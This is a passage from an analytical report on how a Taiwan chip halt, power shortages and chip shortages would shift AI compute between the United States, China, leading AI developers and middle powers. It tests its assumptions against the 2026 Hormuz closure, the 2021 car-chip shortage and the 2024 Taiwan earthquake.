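China's starting stock affects the results less than most other inputs do. If China began with 10% of the baseline instead of 5%, none of the overtaking years in the first column would change. Chip lifetimes matter more. If every chip stopped working after five years, instead of a tenth failing each year, nearly all of the American stock would disappear by the end of 2032, and even the slowest Chinese path would overtake that year. With three-year lives, that would happen in 2030. The loss would be sudden because most of the chips in the 2027 stock are new and would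 reach the age limit at almost the same time. Real chips fail at different ages, so such a sudden loss is unlikely, but in a scenario that uses a fixed lifetime, much of the result can come from that assumption.

H100e can also understate how useful Huawei's chips are for running AI models and overstate how useful they are for training. The chips have a lot of memory bandwidth for their processing power, which helps when running models. Measured by bandwidth, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to equal 2.8 million H100s instead of 1 million. With that figure, overtaking would happen about a year and a half earlier if output doubles annually. Training is harder on Huawei's chips because their software is less mature. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

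### Does the existing stock protect the leader?

Those who expect the United States to stay ahead point out that China would lose suppliers too. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that if war broke out, Washington would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fabs and Intel. If each country disabled the other's fabs and nobody was left making chips, the United States might have the advantage because of its larger stock of chips.

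Control of chipmaking tools strengthens this argument. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that compute will decide the AI race, and that TSMC is within America's sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. It doesn't describe a world without Taiwan, but Chinese fabs also need foreign machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* counts export controls on that equipment among the main obstacles to large-scale chip production in China.

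The opposing argument is that a stock of installed chips can only shrink during a halt, while Chinese factories can keep adding new ones. *Taiwan war timelines* treats the outcome as uncertain for this reason, and suggests that it depends on whether American or Chinese production grows faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026) adds that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system uses 150 suppliers in Taiwan. By contrast, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. The rule would reduce China's losses from a halt, but slow its growth in computing before one.

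Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This widely quoted figure covers chip use across the whole economy, including electronics factories that need ordinary chips, so it is of little help in judging which country would have more AI compute.

| | The stock protects the leader | New production decides |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the halt | Up to about four years | Five years or more |
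| Supply outside Taiwan | Replacement fabs and packaging plants open | Little or nothing reaches American buyers |
| Chinese fabs | Damaged, or short of tools and parts | Intact, with output doubling every year |
| Life of installed chips | Six years or more | About three years |
| Taiwan's surviving fabs | China can't use them | China can use them |

**War damage** in China could make it overtake the United States much later. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that the United States might bomb Chinese fabs, especially if someone had already bombed TSMC's, but that the Chinese fabs would have a good chance of surviving a war that wasn't mainly about AI. If damage stopped all Chinese production for two years and output then doubled annually from 1.5 million H100e, China would overtake in 2034 instead of 2032, assuming the United States got no new chips. Destroying only CXMT's fabs would have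 a large effect, because CXMT makes most of China's HBM.

**Foreign tools** matter for longer. Chinese factories can still buy many of the machines that stack and bond chips, including those from the Austrian company EV Group and the Dutch company Besi. They also need parts and servicing for the foreign machines they already have. In a war, governments allied with the United States would probably stop those exports. If Chinese output then stayed at 1.5 million H100e a year, China's stock could never exceed 15 million, because at that size it would lose 1.5 million a year. Even with no new chips, the United States would stay ahead for almost 17 years. China is trying to make its own tools, so its output is unlikely to stay flat permanently, but it is also hard to justify assuming that output would double every year without foreign tools.

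**Chinese access to Taiwan's fabs** could invalidate the calculation. *Taiwan war timelines* expects that China would have great difficulty getting TSMC's engineers to cooperate after an invasion. A settlement is a more plausible route. China might blockade the island, then offer to lift the blockade in return for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. Chinese companies could then get far more compute than their own fabs can make, so a scenario would need a new estimate of their supply of new chips.

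For a halt in 2028, the evidence favours the first position until at least 2031. China would overtake before then only if chips lasted about three years or Chinese growth went well beyond Epoch AI's optimistic case. After 2031, who leads depends mostly on replacement fabs outside Taiwan.

### A forum simulation of an invasion in 2026

A simulation posted on an online forum in 2025 reached a much more alarming result for the United States. It covers invasions of Taiwan in March and November 2026, neither of which happened, and borrows two fictional companies from *AI 2027*: OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain begins in May 2025 with 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations a month, about nine times as many as DeepCent. Before the invasion, OpenBrain's compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of five.

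An invasion cuts OpenBrain's supply of new chips by a factor of up to 18. Each government also gives its leading company the compute of its domestic rivals, which multiplies that company's installed compute by 2.5. Progress depends on the total number of operations in one version of the calculation and on the square root of compute in another, where extra chips bring diminishing returns. In the first version, if the invasion happens in November, both companies reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations after 41 months.

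The largest flaw is that the invasion cuts only the American supply of new chips. The author writes that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but in the code DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year. Over 41 months, that multiplies its compute by about 245, even before the merger with its rivals. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese memory production don't come close to supporting such growth.

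Which company leads depends on this assumption. In November 2026, after both mergers, OpenBrain has about five times as much compute as DeepCent. DeepCent overtakes it about 13 months later. If both companies' supply of new chips falls by the same factor of 18, OpenBrain still has more than three times as much compute as DeepCent two years after the invasion.

The simulation is also too favourable to the United States because OpenBrain's supply of new chips starts growing 3.4-fold a year again immediately after the cut, as if replacement fabs took no time to build. Separately, one of the written formulas gives OpenBrain a tenth of the starting compute used in the code.

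The simulation also combines the invasion with espionage. In January 2027, DeepCent steals an AI model and is credited with all of OpenBrain's progress up to then. According to the author, the United States would keep its lead in the square-root version without the theft. A scenario with both a halt and a theft should also include a calculation for each one alone, so that readers can tell which of them changed the leader.

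## Working out which companies and countries gain or lose

The stock calculation treats each country as a single owner of chips. In practice, a few companies own most of the chips, other companies rent them, and governments can overrule both. Power shortages, chip shortages and halts favour different companies and countries, so two scenarios with the same loss of compute can put different ones ahead.

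### A power shortage favours places with spare electricity

China is the obvious candidate to gain if power supply limits AI computing. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes the country's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the gap with the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares eight layers of the AI industry and also puts China ahead in energy, but it judges the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

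Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how little the first advantage helps without the second. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power each building can use. They also worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimate that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100e in total. Only two other sites in China seem likely to match it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

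Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, so the 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing equipment at 170 MW and its cost at $6.4 billion. By comparison, a site full of Nvidia B200s needs about 1.1 kW per H100e, including cooling, and costs roughly $44,000–55,000 per H100e.

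power per H100e at Horinger = 170 MW / 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW, before cooling

cost per H100e at Horinger = $6.4 billion / 81,000 ≈ $79,000

Cheap electricity does little to make up for inefficient chips, although some people argue that it can. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 kW of continuous power costs about $920 a year. Free electricity would therefore save $4,600 over five years, or 6% of what Huawei paid to build the capacity.

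Chip scarcity is a bigger problem than efficiency. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and about 11% of them went to Horinger. All 907,000 equal about 690,000 H100e, which is less than two-thirds of Colossus 2. At Horinger's efficiency, they would need about 1.4 GW, which China can easily supply. Horinger should stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's power will double to 351 MW by early 2028, while its compute will grow by only 74%, to 141,000 H100e.

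A power shortage outside China would raise China's share of world compute without giving it any more chips. If Chinese output doubled every year, China would have about 15.5 million H100e at the end of 2030. That would be 2.4% of world compute in the slowing baseline and 5.5% in the severe power branch.

The larger gain would come from buying the chips that other countries couldn't power. In the severe power branch, 72 million H100e of new chips have no electricity in 2028, almost 50 times what Chinese designers could make that year. Nvidia would want to sell them wherever there was power. Who gains from a power shortage therefore depends on export licences as well as electricity supply, and the Gulf states are better placed than China because Washington is more willing to let them buy.

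### A chip shortage favours long contracts and cash

CNAS reports that long-term contracts take up much of the wafer and memory capacity, so latecomers can't get more at any price. TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more.

Companies that can't buy new chips can still rent existing ones, and cash matters most in the rental market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

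Few others can pay such prices. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Universities can afford far less. In fiscal year 2026, Congress approved $30 million for the programme that gives American researchers access to computing power. CNAS calculates that the private sector invests about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding.

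The type of shortage also affects what companies can do with their chips. Memory speed limits how fast models run, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hurts companies that serve many customers more than those that mainly do research.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, mostly in chips that Google designed.

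The leading AI developers mostly rent the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100e) | 90% range | Compute that it or its parent owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | About 5 million (Google) |
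| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | About 2.3 million (Meta) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Most of what it used |

OpenAI has disclosed the most and is the only one of the five to have published its total power capacity over several years. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how much compute the parent companies keep for advertising, search and cloud customers.

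Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that chipmakers had delivered about 20 million by then, compared with 17 million in the baseline. Perhaps 16 million of those were running. The five therefore used about 31% of the delivered capacity, or 38% of the capacity that was running. Dean expected use to become more concentrated, with the two or three largest developers reaching 15–20% each by the end of 2027.

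"Owner" is a loose term. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute as belonging to the cloud company, but outside investors own part of some data centres, and some companies have pledged their chips as collateral for loans. For a scenario, who can decide what runs on the chips matters more than who owns them.

### A halt turns tenants' contracts into a problem

When chipmaking stops, developers can grow only by taking over compute that someone else is using. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they keep growing a third faster than the world total, as Epoch AI assumes in one illustration, they will have about a third of it by the end of 2027. OpenAI has recently quadrupled its compute every year. If chipmaking stopped in January 2028, the two companies could grow at that pace for about ten months, and only by renting all the AI chips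 in the world that they weren't already using.

Most of the compute that AI developers expect to use wouldn't exist yet when a Taiwan disruption began. If a developer plans to quadruple its compute in a year, three-quarters of its year-end total depends on chips that haven't been delivered. Suppliers probably wouldn't owe much for failing to deliver them, since commercial contracts commonly excuse failures caused by war.

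Contracts for chips already running should hold until they expire. Suppose a developer rents 100 units on three-year contracts that expire evenly, and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year without replacement. The developer is sure of only 60 units after one year, 27 after two and none after three. A company that owns 100 units still has 90, 81 and 73. The developer could renew its contracts, but the price would be far higher, and the chips' owners might prefer to keep them for their own use.

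Google has the strongest reason to do so, because it competes with its tenant Anthropic. Moving all of Google's compute to DeepMind would give DeepMind roughly three times as much as it used in December 2025. But Google would have to shut down most of its cloud business and many search and advertising features, so it would probably move only part of its compute. Amazon and Microsoft have much less advanced models of their own and earn more by renting to Anthropic and OpenAI. Oracle has no leading model. A tenant's risk in a halt therefore depends on which company it rents from. There is little public information about the length and terms of these contracts.

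The positions could reverse quickly. For example, in 2026 SpaceXAI rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, giving up its own use of the site. In a long halt, SpaceXAI could take the site back when the contract ended.

### Governments can redirect compute

The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Under it, the president can require companies to fill government orders ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A cloud company with such an order would have to serve the government's chosen user first, whatever it had promised its other customers.

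*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used the law broadly, stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise favoured industries. In June 2026, Donald Trump used it to increase weapon supplies depleted by the war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). The law also came up that February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its AI models (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). These cases make it plausible that Washington would use the law to allocate compute in a war over Taiwan. Congress has to renew most of the law's powers periodically, so a writer should check that they are still in force on the scenario's date.

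Redirecting compute can make up for much of the lost growth, but only once. If the government had given OpenAI the compute of all five developers in December 2025, OpenAI would have had 3.5 times as much, an increase that would take about eleven months at its usual rate of growth. The forum simulation of an invasion used a smaller factor, 2.5. The transfer would also take compute from hundreds of millions of users and destroy much of the revenue that pays for it. OpenAI would have to make its software work on Google's and Amazon's chips too, so the effective gain would be smaller and take longer to arrive.

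### Export controls decide who else gets chips

CNAS argues that exports are zero-sum in a chip shortage, since each chip that goes to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. In March 2026, for example, uncertainty over licences held up sales of Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, to China. Nvidia moved the H200's production capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

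The argument is sound as long as chips are the binding constraint. It fails in a severe power shortage, because exporting chips that nobody in America can plug in doesn't reduce American companies' computing power. Those exports could still help China a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs as many operations as an H100, so this is about 3 million H100e, compared with roughly 1.1 million that Chinese designers should add in 2026. Exports on that scale would matter more to China than any plausible change in its electricity supply.

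Smuggling would have to be enormous to have a comparable effect. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, Nvidia should get nine times as much compute as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory.

Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, puts this remote compute at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is more than half of the 5 million H100e that China might have at home by then.

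A new American rule is meant to close this route. Its stated purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and has two main parts.

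- **Remote access.** Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future exports.
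- **Five more countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

The threshold is low. An H100 scores about 15,800 units, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

To keep 1 million H100e under the limit, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 separate data centres. Dividing one large site on paper wouldn't help, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked sites. If Washington enforces the rule and grants few licences, Chinese developers will lose most of their remote compute well before a halt in 2028. That isn't certain, because the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's legal claims contestable. Donald Trump was also trying to preserve a trade truce with China when the rule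 came out, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

A halt would weaken the rule's threat to cut existing data centres off from future American chips, because there would be no new chips to withhold. A Malaysian operator might then earn more by continuing to serve Chinese customers. Washington would have to rely on other penalties, such as sanctions or cutting off spare parts.

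### Middle powers depend on other countries' chips

Only about 18% of AI compute is outside the United States and China. Middle powers (countries with significant economies but no leading AI industry) share that 18%, though American cloud companies own much of it.

They have few other suppliers. In September 2026, Huawei shelved a plan to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded what it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The November rule exempts American buyers, which gives American companies a further advantage in the five countries it covers. Malaysia may well keep attracting data centres, but more of them will belong to Microsoft or Amazon.

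A government still has some influence over a data centre on its own soil. It can tax the site, cut its power or, in an emergency, seize it. Seizure would be much less useful than you would expect from the H100e figure, because the operator's staff, software and best models would mostly be elsewhere. A government that expects a halt could get more by signing a contract in advance to reserve part of the site for local users.

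### Why a share of compute is not a share of capability

The amount of work a developer's models can do is roughly proportional to its compute, but the quality of its best model depends on compute much less closely.

One reason is that better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. In a hypothetical case where the requirement falls threefold every year, a developer with less compute reaches the leader's current level after

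lag in years = ln(leader's compute / follower's compute) / ln(3)

With 72 units against 10, the lag is 1.8 years, but the real gap is much smaller. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year despite the difference in compute, and Goujon and colleagues judged the two sides to be level in August 2026. In research that *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

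National totals exaggerate the gap between the US and China, partly because no American developer controls all of the country's compute. China's entire stock at the end of 2025, about 1.9 million H100 equivalents, was close to what OpenAI alone used. Developers also need much of their compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between that and research.

Followers can also skip much of the research. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and a follower that knows which experiments succeeded doesn't have to repeat the failures. It can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method called distillation. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists these outputs, smuggled chips and rented chips as three American sources that helped Chinese developers keep up. In Parekh's account,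 Washington and the American developers move against all three in November 2026, and the American lead grows from between three and six months to nine months, which would still be far less than 1.8 years.

Better methods would also reduce the effect of a halt. If the compute needed for a result kept falling to a third each year, the same chips could produce nine times as many results after two years. In the baseline, compute would also have grown 6.8 times, so the world would have far less AI than expected, but still more than before the halt. That rate of improvement may not last, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need compute. A developer that splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI does, could double its research compute by no longer serving customers, but it would then need another source of money. That would most likely be governments,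 which would gain more say over what developers do.

A scenario should track the quality of each country's models separately from the amount of compute it has to run them. After two years in which the United States gets no new chips, Chinese models might be nearly as good as American ones, but the United States would have six to eight times as much compute as China.

### Does access to models matter more than owning chips?

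Some critics of chip policy think that ownership gets too much attention, because most of the benefit from AI goes to whoever puts it to good use. A factory in Brazil can rent the same model as one in Ohio, and if Brazilian rules let it automate faster, Brazil gains more. The history of oil supports this view, since countries that used oil to industrialise gained more than many of those that pumped it. The critics also think chips will tend to go wherever people earn the most from them, whatever governments do.

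This argument is strong in normal times and applies quite well to a slow power limit. It is weaker in a chip shortage, because suppliers ration access. For example, Anthropic tightened its peak-hour usage limits in 2026. If the chip supply halts, the owners of existing chips decide whom to serve, and their governments can decide for them. Foreign customers would probably lose access first.

Open-weight models protect users against losing access to a model, but users still need chips to run it. A country with a downloaded model and 10,000 H100e can run only a small fraction of the AI workers that it could previously have rented. Renting is also a poor substitute for owning chips in some work, such as a developer's use of its own unreleased models to speed up AI research. Owning chips therefore matters most in scenarios about military advantage or automated AI research, while access to rented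 computing matters most in scenarios about ordinary economic growth.

### Winners and losers by shock

All three shocks reduce the world's total compute, so "gains" in this table means an actor improves its position relative to others. The entries for a halt assume that it lasts one to four years.

| Actor | Power shortage | Chip shortage | Halt in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Mixed: plenty of money, but many sites on crowded American grids | Gain: they can pay, though Google has also run short of packaging | Gain most: they can move chips from other uses to their own models |
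| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | Mixed, for the same reason | Gain: rents rise | Gain: they control scarce chips, but have weaker models or none |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Mixed: they can rent from whoever has power | Gain on smaller rivals by outbidding them | Lose as contracts expire, unless the government puts them first |
| SpaceXAI | Gains: it has its own gas turbines | Mixed: it can use its chips or rent them out | Gains: it owns most of its chips |
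| Universities and small developers | Lose if cloud companies pass on the shortage | Lose most | Lose, though open-weight models help |
| United States | Loses if other countries have power and can buy chips | Gains on countries lower in the queue | Keeps its lead until at least 2031 |
| China | Gains a larger share, but few extra chips without looser export controls | Mixed: its own memory is already short | Gains slowly from its own fabs, but loses rented compute abroad |
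| Middle powers with spare power | Gain, if Washington grants licences | Lose, unless American companies build there | Lose access to models, but have some hold over local data centres |
| Other middle powers | Lose little directly | Lose: prices rise and Huawei isn't selling | Lose most: few chips and no guaranteed access |

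## Checking the branches against past supply shocks

All the branches rest on assumptions about who gets what is left when an input runs short, how long stocks last and how far companies can trust orders. We can test these assumptions against three recent shocks: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the car-chip shortage of 2021 and the Taiwan earthquake of April 2024.

### What the Hormuz closure cut off

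The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the closure disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%.

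Taiwan looked badly exposed, partly because it gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the island's chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, a group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

The disruption has also lasted much longer than the first announcements implied. In April, the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire that would reopen the strait. In June, Taiwan's state-owned gas importer said Qatari LNG could start arriving again in early September (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). But an attack hit a Qatari tanker in the strait on 7 July, and in September The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that shipments to important Asian and European buyers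 would stay suspended into early December. Strikes in March had also damaged Qatar's main export plant, so reopening the strait would not have restored full supply. gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported that by 10 November Qatar was loading about half as much LNG as before the war. A scenario that ended the gas shock with the April ceasefire would have ended it more than seven months too early.

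### Epoch AI's prediction

On 10 April, Epoch AI predicted that even a long closure probably wouldn't interrupt AI chipmaking. It rated the risk as low for Asian fabs and American data centres, medium for data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia, medium to high for those in the Gulf, and high for Gulf investment in AI.

The argument about fabs starts with TSMC's electricity bill. TSMC used 25,000 GWh in 2024, which cost about $3 billion at the average industrial price. Epoch AI puts this at under 3% of revenue. The true share was probably just above 3%, since the bill comes to NT$95 billion and TSMC (2024) reported revenue of NT$760 billion for the third quarter, but the difference hardly matters. If nothing else changes, the price rise that would wipe out a company's operating profit is

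break-even price multiple = 1 + operating margin / electricity's share of revenue

TSMC's operating margin was about 60% in the second quarter of 2026. Electricity costs equal 3% of its revenue, so electricity prices would have to rise 21-fold before TSMC stopped making money. A 70% rise would reduce its margin by about two percentage points, and TSMC could probably pass that cost on to Nvidia.

Planned data centres are less protected from higher electricity prices. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000, so electricity takes nearly 7% of revenue. A cloud company with a 10% margin would lose its whole margin if electricity cost 2.5 times as much. Existing data centres would keep running even then, because their owners have already paid for the chips, but some new projects would no longer be worth building.

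The argument about helium also depends on chipmakers outbidding other users. Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmaking uses 24% of the world's helium. If a third of the supply disappeared, chipmakers could still get their full amount if all other users, including hospitals and laboratories, cut their combined consumption from 76% of the original supply to 43%.

### How the prediction turned out

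The first reports from TSMC were weak evidence either way. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held six days after the prediction, TSMC said it had safety stocks of helium and several suppliers, and that Taiwan's government had secured enough LNG through at least May. With those stocks, the fabs would have kept running in April whether or not anyone had found new supplies.

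Later results are more informative. TSMC used more of its capacity in the second quarter than in the first, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and raised its investment budget for the year. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, 41% more than a year earlier and above the top of TSMC's forecast. Gross margin fell from 67.7% to 66.4%, which TSMC attributed mainly to the start-up of its 2-nanometre lines. In April it had warned that higher gas and chemical prices might reduce profits, but any such effect was too small to stand out.

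Epoch AI was therefore right about fabs, but the closure tested only part of its reasoning, because the Taiwanese state absorbed much of the shock and TSMC never had to outbid anyone for electricity. Taipower, the state power company, expected to spend over NT$120 billion more on fuel in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026*). The government nevertheless kept electricity prices unchanged through December and planned to seek NT$71.1 billion in public funding first (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher*). TSMC could easily have paid more, since NT$120 billion is 16% of its net profit for the third quarter alone.

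Helium followed the prediction more closely. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026). Smaller and less profitable chipmakers noticed the shortage more than TSMC did. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected to lose about half a percentage point of margin in each quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. One of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers restricted deliveries to the Minnesota chipmaker. But as late as November, a chemistry professor quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any company shutting a plant.

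The size of the helium shock depended on how much the rest of the world could still sell and whether it could reach Taiwan. Taiwan's 88% dependence on Qatar was a very poor guide. Anyone who had used that figure to estimate lost chip production in March 2026 would have predicted a near halt in fabrication.

Epoch AI's warnings about the Gulf are harder to score. Iran had hit Oracle and Amazon data centres there by April and threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI, but good figures on cancelled projects or withdrawn investment since then are hard to find. Even if both warnings were correct, the effect on total compute was probably small. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would hold about 0.9 million H100e, or 3% of the baseline flow for 2026, and its chips could go to another site as long as chips remain scarcer than power. Epoch AI puts Gulf investment in AI at tens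 of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's total capital spending may soon exceed $1 trillion.

### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Early in the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a downturn. Demand recovered quickly, but by then chipmakers had given the capacity to other customers. CNAS describes cars worth tens of thousands of dollars left unfinished for lack of chips that cost a few dollars, and cites an estimate that the shortage cost the industry $210 billion in 2021.

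This fits poorly with the theory that the buyer with the most at stake gets the supply. A carmaker could have paid 100 times the normal price for a $5 chip and still made money on a $40,000 car. But paying more couldn't get the chips made quickly, because the production lines were full, a wafer takes months to process, and a car can't use a chip designed for a phone. Helium from Wyoming, by contrast, can replace helium from Qatar.

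AI hardware is more like car chips than helium because buyers who outbid others must still wait for the chips to be made. If a phone maker gave up its place on TSMC's production line today, the AI company that bought that place would wait about four months for extra chips. In a chip-supply branch, rich buyers should therefore gain an advantage over poorer ones only after a delay, which long contracts can make much longer.

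The duplicate orders of 2021 also made the shortage look worse, which encouraged customers to order even more. Suppose customers need 100 chips and suppliers can make 80. In each round, customers raise their orders enough to get 100 chips if suppliers fill the same share of orders as in the round before.

| Round | Chips ordered | Share of orders filled | Orders relative to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
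| 1 | 100 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 125 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 156 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 195 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 244 | 33% | 3.1 |

The real shortage is 20 chips throughout, but by the fifth round orders are three times the supply. If suppliers expand to 244 chips, more than half their capacity will be idle once customers stop over-ordering. Real customers order less mechanically than this, but the glut that followed the 2021 shortage was slow to clear. TSMC (2023) was still warning of "continued inventory adjustment" in its outlook for the last quarter of 2023, which means customers were using up old stock instead of ordering more.

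Order books are therefore poor evidence of how large a shortage is or how long it will last. In November 2025, Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. In the example, a real shortfall of one-fifth is enough to produce that ratio. To guard against inflated orders, TSMC also asks its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies, what they plan to buy. That probably helps, but cloud companies competing for the same AI customers can overestimate demand too.

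### The earthquake of April 2024

A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast on 3 April 2024. TSMC evacuated some fabs but reported that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and that its fabs had fully recovered by the end of the third day. It scrapped some unfinished wafers and expected to make up most of the lost production within the same quarter. It put its losses at about NT$3 billion after insurance, less than half a percent of its revenue for the quarter.

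The recovery was quick because the fabs kept their power and their EUV machines were undamaged. The earthquake is therefore better evidence about brief interruptions, and it doesn't contradict Gelsinger's 90-day minimum for restarting a stopped fab. If all of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stopped for three days in 2028, about 0.8 million H100e would arrive late. That is under 1% of the slowing baseline's flow for the year, so an event that short doesn't need its own branch.

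### Scarce inputs and absent inputs

An input is scarce when some of it still reaches the market and buyers can compete for it. It is absent when none can reach the factory in time, whatever the buyer offers. The most profitable buyers can get everything they need from a scarce supply as long as

their share of normal consumption ≤ the share of normal supply that still arrives

For helium in 2026, the shares were 24% and 67%, so chipmakers would have run short only if the world had lost more than three-quarters of its supply. The second share must count only supply that can reach the buyer. Taiwan could replace Qatari helium with American helium because its ports stayed open throughout the Hormuz crisis. During a blockade with closed airspace, Taiwan might have no helium even if it were cheap everywhere else.

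The difference also changes how long a reserve lasts:

days covered = reserve in days of normal use / share of deliveries missing

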